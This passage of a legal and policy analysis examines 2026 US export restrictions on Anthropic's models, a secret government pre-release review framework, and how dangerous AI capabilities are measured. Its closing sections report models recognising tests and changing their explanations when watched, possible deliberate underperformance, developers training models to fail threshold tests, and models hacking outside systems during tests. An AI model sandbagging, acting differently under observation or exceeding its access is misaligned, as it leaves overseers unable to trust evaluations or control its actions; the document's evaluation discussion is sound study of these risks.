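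These questions would have been useful to ask in June, because a Chinese company made one of the models that, by Anthropic's account, could reproduce the Amazon demonstration. It was therefore doubtful whether an American control could keep that ability from spreading. But Commerce sent the letter without an interagency review. S&P Global reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, contrasted "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That contrast may fully justify skipping the review under section 744.22(b), but it is a weaker justification under section 4817, where the power to send a letter covers technology that the interagency process has identified. The government could reply that Congress allowed interim controls so that Commerce would not have to wait for that process to finish, although this reading gives little weight to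 the word "identified".

In their letter to Lutnick of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before it treated the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority it had to bypass the process. They cited paragraph (b)(2)(B), but the requirement for public comment is in (a)(2)(C). Paragraph (b)(2)(B) is relevant because it directs the Secretary to consider end uses and end users when setting the level of a control, and Commerce's June letter treated a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer alike.

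Neither ground requires Commerce to test the item, publish its evidence or hear from the company before it sends a letter.

### What review the recipient gets

A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence. Government departments review the application under an existing executive order, and the Secretary must consider what the Director of National Intelligence reports about the threat. If the departments disagree about an emerging technology, a committee may decide by majority vote. This is a check on the Commerce Department, but the departments judge the proposed export, not whether the letter was justified. The procedure also suits a company that ships machines to a known buyer better than one that sells subscriptions to the public.

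US agencies normally work under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice of new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. Section 4821, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4822*, exempts functions under the export control statute from the rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Its two exceptions concern penalties, so Anthropic would have had a right to a formal hearing if the department had tried to fine it for disobeying the letter, but not before the letter took effect. The section also requires the President to give two congressional committees advance notice, with reasons, of any amendment to the regulations. A letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so this requirement presumably does not apply to it either.

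Courts can still stop an agency that acts beyond the powers Congress gave it (*ultra vires*), but such claims are hard to win, as the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, for using forced labour. Changji argued that Congress had authorised listings for threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, but not for human rights abuses. The court held that this claim was unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the listing.

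A challenger in Changji's position must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. An ordinary misreading of a statute or a wrong finding of fact is not enough. The court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It gave officials extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security. It also relied on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless the law prohibits it.

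The court also doubted that a company can bring an *ultra vires* claim when an agency breaks its own regulations. This matters for hosted models because the best-developed arguments against the June order come from BIS's regulations and guidance. A challenger would do better to rely on a statutory requirement, such as the one in section 4817 that the interagency process identify the technology.

The written rules gave Changji more protection than Anthropic. BIS's rule for the Entity List requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company is acting against American interests. The court held that Changji's claim under this rule would fail as well. The appeal did not decide Changji's claim that its constitutional right to due process was violated, so constitutional claims remain a possible route to review.

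### Whether a prompt is an export

Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might have meant to control: the model's weights, access to the running model, and the model's outputs.

The model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards. It would not affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt.

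The June letter went further and restricted access. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a model does not release its technology, because the user gets an answer to a question without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when the provider transfers no technology or source code. These opinions are still on the BIS website. In a report on the order carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, export control experts took the same view of remote access to AI models.

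The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a rival copy much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. The exclusion applies even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work. The comparison is persuasive about the existing rule, but it does not show that distillation is harmless. A limit on bulk questioning would address distillation more directly than a ban on every foreign user.

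Commerce could also base the order on the model's outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model writes instructions for a controlled cyberweapon, those instructions might qualify as technology, and the user certainly receives them. Another article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already generate controlled technical information, but that the rules suit discrete transfers between known parties better than unlimited answers to anonymous users. This theory would require Commerce to specify the outputs and the controlled items, and the June letter named neither. It would also make the quality of Anthropic's filters legally important, as Rozenshtein notes, because a ban on all access makes sense only if the filters cannot stop the controlled outputs.

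In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority. The bill is reasonable evidence of what legislators believed, but it would carry little weight in court. When Changji made a similar argument about a human rights bill, the D.C. Circuit replied that the bill might simply settle a disputed point and that an unenacted bill has no legal force.

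In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials think a jailbreak has exposed a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That caution is easy to defend at first, but the Act never requires anyone to settle the merits, so an order can stay in force without that happening.

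BIS issued a rule on 15 November 2026 that restricts remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this with BIS's earlier advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the regulations. BIS had reasoned that a company renting out computing power ships nothing to the customer. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they are going to a data centre that sells more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The firm doubts that BIS has the authority for all of the rule, especially as BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

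The rule gives only limited support to the June letter because it restricts how the new owner of an exported physical chip may use it. A customer who sends a prompt to a model on American servers has not received a chip. BIS announced the change publicly and will take comments for 60 days after publication, but the rule had not appeared in the Federal Register by 18 November and so had not taken effect. The rule would also give BIS a new power to send "is informed" letters about specified items.

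### Legion's lawsuit and the First Amendment

Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court, but one of its customers did. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, the order cut off Legion's software developers in Canada, and the company asked the judge to set the order aside. Legion's main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), is that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions statute.

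Legion described its losses as "immediate, irreparable and existential". "Existential" may be too strong, since Anthropic's older models remained available, but Legion had built its development work around Fable 5. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a broader reason for the lawsuit in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, asking what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

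The case ended without a ruling. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Legion had sued on the eleventh day of an eighteen-day order, so a court had only about a week to rule before the order was lifted. The government therefore kept its claim to this power without having to defend it, and Lutnick reserved the right to use it again.

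Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment to US sanctions law protects. The amendment stops the President from using emergency economic powers to block the exchange of existing information across borders. The Harvard essay links this rule, and a similar exception in the export regulations for widely disseminated software, to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. It describes the Berman Amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack, but this is only partly right, because Section 4817 forbids the Secretary to control any technology that the Berman Amendment protects. If Fable's answers qualified as informational materials, the letter's second ground would probably fail. The military-intelligence ground might survive, because Section 4817's ban applies only to controls under its own subsection.

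The argument is harder to make for a hosted model. The sanctions exception covers existing materials such as books, but a model generates its answer after the user asks. The exception for widely disseminated software also fits poorly, because Anthropic's customers use Fable 5 without receiving a copy.

A claim under the First Amendment itself would not depend on these definitions. An American customer could raise the serious objection that the order was too broad because it cut off a huge amount of lawful information to prevent a small amount of dangerous help. The government would answer that it was restricting what a machine can do for an attacker, regardless of any opinions in its output, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security. Foreign users outside the United States would have a weaker case than Legion, because US courts generally do not give them First Amendment rights.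 No court has ruled on these points for the June order.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

Anthropic has brought its own First Amendment case over a different government measure. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, calling the designation unlawful retaliation.

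The measure comes from procurement law. Under one of the main statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Defense Secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military systems. The Secretary must find that this is necessary to reduce the risk of an adversary sabotaging or subverting the system, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. These findings are more specific than anything the June letter required, but they concern whether the military can trust a supplier, and a model's capability doesn't determine that.

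Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She also saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's petition in a parallel case. It held that the Defense Secretary had reasonably concluded that Claude was a supply chain risk and had not violated the company's rights to due process or free speech (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter,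 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). In October, the California case was still before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states.

The earlier dispute could also help a challenger show that the June order was retaliation. Hegseth publicly welcomed the order and wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic. But Lutnick signed the June letter, and the Commerce Department gave a different reason for it. A challenger would need evidence that hostility to Anthropic's views influenced Lutnick's decision, and Hegseth's later approval is weak evidence of that.

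Under ordinary judicial review, Lin examined the officials' evidence and motives. A court hearing an *ultra vires* claim under the export statute would have much less room to do so. The two courts in these cases still disagreed, and neither was deciding how dangerous Claude's abilities were.

### A licence requirement without a technical test

Congress and BIS wrote these powers to control who receives an item, so none of them sets a level at which a model becomes too dangerous to supply. Rozenshtein calls the June order a "standardless export letter", and its withdrawal also lacked a standard. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributes the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, but gives no measure of how far those risks had fallen or needed to fall.

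Export law can accommodate a technical threshold. The November rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across the chips that the restricted companies use. Exporters can calculate that total, and outsiders can judge how strict the threshold is. WilmerHale calls it notably low and expects it to affect more companies than the threshold in an earlier Biden administration rule would have. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar for models by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a control in a temporary category of its list. Every developer would then at least know where the line was. Choosing the features would be the hard part, because a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on the attacker's skill, the safeguards and the other tools available, whereas a chip's processing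 performance follows from its design.

Without a published threshold, officials can use the letter as a threat. At the July hearing that S&P Global covered, Kessler warned that BIS could restrict the models of developers who skip the pre-release sharing set out in the June executive order. That sharing is formally voluntary, but a developer that declines it cannot look up what BIS would have to find before sending another letter.

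## Government review before release and its unpublished criteria

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show their new models to the government before release. It remains the basis of US policy on such reviews. The order is public, but the government has kept secret the tests it uses to decide which models the order covers and the rules for reviewing them.

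### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, they had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government early access to it. The tests concern only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the order.

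Lawyers and commentators disagree about which agency runs the tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a consortium led by the NSA, and De Mooy also describes an NSA-led group. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* instead names the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The order's text supports McDermott's account because it gives the work jointly to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA's director, and puts none of them in charge.

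The NSA still has the most influence, because its director makes the final "determination" after consulting other officials. The wording does not make clear whether this means setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both. The Commerce Department has only a right to be consulted. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a draft from May and describes this right as a late addition.

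Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after the partners get the model. BGR reports that the May draft allowed the government up to ninety days and that some industry officials had pushed for fourteen. The developer and the government are supposed to "collaborate" in choosing the partners, but the order doesn't settle who decides if they disagree.

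Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the June export controls on Anthropic a stark contradiction of this promise. The controls conflict with the disclaimer's spirit but do not breach its text, which only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a compulsory licence. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. It also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on the order to sue officials who kept its model for longer than thirty days.

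### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Officials asked for changes to a release before the framework existed. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and had planned to offer it to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress quotes the company as saying that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 came out the next day (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

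The public's thirteen-day wait would have been a modest delay under known rules, but the agencies still had until 1 August to set the threshold for a covered model, so it isn't clear that GPT-5.6 met any agreed definition when officials made their request. The thirty-day limit did not apply either, because this delay came after the trusted partners had received the model. De Mooy complains that the episode left unclear when the time limit starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it expires.

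It is also unclear who picked the early users. OpenAI said that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which may mean only that officials knew the names. CNBC's sources said that officials had begun to choose the organisations themselves. For Mythos 5, at least, the government had final authority over the list of approved users, since Lutnick kept the right to change it.

De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for joining them. She thinks the list may be the most consequential part of the process. This is plausible because a bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems weeks before a competitor can. If officials choose which banks get early access, they should be able to explain the choice to those they left out.

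Other companies took part without a known dispute. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release.

### What companies learned in August

A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented it to those three and other invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reports that they could not scan or photograph the document, so they are largely relying on their memory of the rules they accepted.

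Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an earlier story from 4 August, describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

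That last request is sensible because further training can change what a model does, so a test of an early version may soon be out of date. But if the testers find a serious problem, the company learns of it when it has already planned the launch and has little time to fix anything.

"State of the art" is a poor test of danger because it is relative. The best model on the market always meets it, even if it is barely better than the one before, and stops meeting it once competitors overtake it, although it is just as useful to an attacker. The classified cyber threshold may make the definition more precise, but Axios' sources still did not know in September how the government would define a covered model, how a company should approach the government, or who would review the model. One of them summarised the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A developer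 can ask about a particular model, as the order allows, but the answer won't help it much in planning the next one.

The framework leaves out open models and specifies that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This is odd for security, because a review before release matters most when nobody can recall the weights afterwards. One explanation is that the process depends on cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That explains why the framework leaves out Chinese developers, but not why it leaves out American ones. Officials may have noticed the gap, since they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

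### The attempt to obtain the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued in early September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), published on the group's website. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for itself and three other defendants, listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and refused to release any part of them. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The most detailed account of the reply is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, which links to the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms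 the refusal and reports that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

The government cited three exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires agencies to withhold, and Exemption 5 protects privileged internal documents such as drafts and legal advice. The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because the executive order classifies the tests but not the framework. When Axios asked about this in August, a White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean that the government would broadcast something to everyone. Officials may have classified the document or part of it, perhaps because it mentions the secret threshold. Exemption 5 seems an awkward fit for a finished text that officials had shown to outside companies, though a judge who sees the document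 might disagree.

The White House had not published the framework by the end of November, and no leaked copy appears to have surfaced. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarises a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both facts fit the policy if American testers had finished with Astra first. If the official was right,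 the US had been applying an unpublished rule that affected an allied government's safety tests, though it may be reasonable for a government to want to test models made in its own country first.

### The Joint Commitment and the task force

While the framework stayed secret, the administration published a different agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, after a summer of incidents in which AI models hacked into outside systems during tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the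 board.

The Joint Commitment covers more than the classified tests, including biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether its model is too dangerous to release, and the commitment sets no threshold for that decision. It also has no legal force, as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* points out, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept that turning the promises into law may make sense later.

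The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this approach because companies can choose their own auditors and the government doesn't have to license anyone. Its main complaint is that the document specifies the companies' duties but not the government's. The companies still do not know when officials may intervene, on what grounds or with which tools. Cato adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. If so, the document could become enforceable against the companies that signed it without limiting what the government may do to them.

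The administration has also set up an AI task force, apparently the body that President Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its members met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board committee review by that date. The standards could be useful, especially if the companies publish them. But the milestones concern how companies supervise themselves, and developers cannot learn from them what the NSA is testing for or what would lead officials to hold back a model.

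The United States also has not joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security", the main international effort of the autumn. Canada, France and four other countries backed the call, under which companies agree to allow some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that joined and the US and Chinese governments among those that did not.

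### A request or a licence

A White House official told CNBC in June that the White House runs a voluntary process and does not approve private companies' releases. The order supports this account, since it does not require developers to submit a model or wait for an answer, and it sets no penalty for refusing. A company may also want to take part because government testers can find problems that its staff missed. De Mooy notes that the company could also advertise that its model had completed the review.

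The Center for American Progress argues that the process is voluntary in name only. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one. In its view, OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. A source familiar with the discussions gave Axios a fairly similar account, saying that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

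Critics on the right largely agree. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that he expected to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's policy. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

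The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It worries that secret rules would allow favouritism. In its hypothetical example, an administration gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but nobody outside the process could easily rule it out.

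The evidence supports something between the two accounts. A true licence requirement forbids release without permission, and the United States has no such rule for AI models. OpenAI's decision to wait does not by itself prove coercion, because a company can agree to a two-week delay to keep good relations. But the request came from an agency with means to enforce it. Commerce had used its export powers against a competitor that same month, and Kessler warned in July that it could do so again if developers skipped the review. The clearest test would be a company that openly declined to take part and released a powerful model anyway. No such case has come to light, so developers have to guess the consequences, and a cautious company will probably expect them to be severe.

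### How much needs to be secret

The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about why it was keeping the framework private, but there are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A realistic test of hacking ability may use flaws that nobody has fixed, or imitate systems that the government particularly wants to protect, so publishing it would help attackers. A foreign intelligence service could also use detailed results to work out which model is worth stealing.

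Published tests are also easier to game. Developers usually want high scores, but a company that wants to avoid a review would prefer its model to score just below the threshold. If it knew the exact tasks, it could train the model to refuse or fail them while leaving similar abilities intact.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks and the detailed results, but much weaker reasons to hide the framework, because the companies with the strongest motive to game the process have already seen it. Those who have not seen it include smaller developers, Congress, allied governments and the public. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the text published and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Semafor also found concern that companies which know little about the review may not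 volunteer for it.

In reply to the argument for secrecy, De Mooy says that export controls have for decades combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods. The government published the key lengths at which encryption software came under control and the performance figures at which computer hardware did, so exporters could work out their obligations without learning how the government would try to break a code. She proposes the same for AI, with a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by secret tests.

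The comparison is sound as an argument about secrecy but less helpful as a guide to writing the threshold, because anyone can measure the length of an encryption key, whereas a model's hacking ability has to be tested. If the government announced only that a score of 70 on a classified test triggered a review, developers would learn almost nothing. The government would have to describe the ability in words, for example as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a well-defended network without human help. Developers could then test for that ability themselves, though they and the NSA would sometimes disagree about the result. A public screen based on computing power would be easier to apply but would miss models that improve through later training that takes little computing power.

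The government could publish the maximum length of a review, the conditions for becoming a trusted partner and the official responsible for the decision without revealing any test questions. De Mooy also wants models to be released by default when the review period ends, unless the government cites a legal power to hold them back. She wants the government to publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and to classify only specific technical findings.

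According to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross cited national security when he instructed CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. His office also refused to release any part of the seven-page framework.

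## How a model's dangerous capability can be measured

A capability standard that could support a legal restriction needs seven things. It has to state the threat (who would do what harm), specify tasks that represent that harm, and set rules for elicitation. It also needs a baseline from people or existing tools, a threshold at which the ability counts as dangerous, and a margin of error. A second tester also has to be able to repeat the result.

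Public guidance covers many of these parts. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft guide to benchmark tests in January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, which a computer usually scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. In July, testing bodies from nine countries and the EU built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

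The EU's guidance is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers of the most capable models can follow to help show they comply with the AI Act. British practice is easiest to see in the test designs that the UK AI Security Institute publishes with its results, such as those in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

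| Part | International Network guide | UK AISI cyber tests | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Testers define the ability they want to measure | An attacker already inside a small company's network | Four named risks, with scenarios written by the developer |
| Tasks | Advice on choosing benchmarks | Short hacking challenges and two simulated networks | Any suitable state-of-the-art method |
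| Elicitation | Detailed rules | Published limits on how much text a model may process | Effort that at least matches likely attackers |
| Baseline | Recommended where useful | Experts' times, some measured and some estimated | Human scores, where applicable |
| Threshold | None | None | Chosen by each developer |
| Margin of error | Confidence intervals or similar | Ranges around the main estimates | A safety margin chosen by the developer |
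| Second tester | Full records, so that others can check | A published description of the simulated networks | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The largest gap is the threshold at which a test result counts as dangerous. The International Network's guide does not explain how to interpret results. It also omits uplift studies, tests of safeguards, and tests of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. These three kinds of test are the most likely to matter in a dispute over a restriction.

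NIST has other drafts in progress. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists one on managing the risk of misuse, and in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST asked for comments on a general evaluation framework by October. CAISI also expects to write voluntary guidelines for more kinds of test. None of this advice would bind an official who wanted to restrict a model.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

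The EU code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It describes the cyber risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. That description is too broad to test. A usable standard might specify a criminal with ordinary programming skills who wants to take over a hospital's network within a week. Government hackers already have the skills to do that, so a test of whether a model helps them would use a harder task, such as finding unknown flaws in a well-defended system.

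The tasks then have to represent the chosen threat. The International Network warns that automatic scoring leads testers to favour abilities that are easy to score, and recommends checking a sample of the scores against human judgement. In UK AISI's short hacking challenges, the model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The 73% does not measure the chance that a real attack would succeed, because each challenge tests a particular skill in isolation and a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines.

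Developers may also train a model on a public test, deliberately or because the questions appear in text collected from the web. The model can then score well without having the ability being tested. The usual remedy is to keep the questions or the answers private. According to Defense One (2026), NIST has started a voluntary programme that takes this approach, in which models process data that NIST does not intend for training. Its first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not measure dangerous abilities.

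A developer cannot check hidden tasks for mistakes, so a result based on them is harder to challenge. The classified US benchmark has this problem too. A second tester could check the tasks on the developer's behalf, and the government could publish old tasks once it had replaced them.

### How hard the testers try

For elicitation, the International Network's guide recommends that, as a starting point, testers use two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% of the tasks to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Adjusting prompts on the tasks used for the final score could overstate the model's ability. The guide also instructs testers to record whether the safeguards were on and which jailbreaks they tried.

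The EU code requires testers to get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares eight developers' practices with this rule in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The reported methods include flexible limits on text in cyber tests and, in some biology tests, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts works. Under that scoring, a model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts would be counted as solving the task about 67% of the time.

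Models process text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. To compare models over time, UK AISI limits its short challenges to 2.5 million tokens, and accepts that this understates what the newest models can do. It allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and the results were still improving at that limit. No test can therefore establish the most that a model could ever do. A legal standard could instead set the token limit at roughly what the attacker in its scenario could afford.

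A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI models' abilities, observed substantial situational awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that its later GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised when it was being watched and changed its explanations, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The International Network adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet have a good way to measure this.

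Test awareness mainly makes low scores less reliable, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately fail a task it can do. A model that completes a simulated attack without cheating has at least the ability that the simulation requires. The EU code calls for techniques that reduce deliberate underperformance, such as further training on the tested skill, and for monitoring after release. A regulator could also treat a low score as inconclusive if other evidence suggested that the model had recognised the test.

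### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI's best-known cyber test is a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

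The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the earlier version's three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the newer version's six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Chance alone could explain the difference between the versions on this network.

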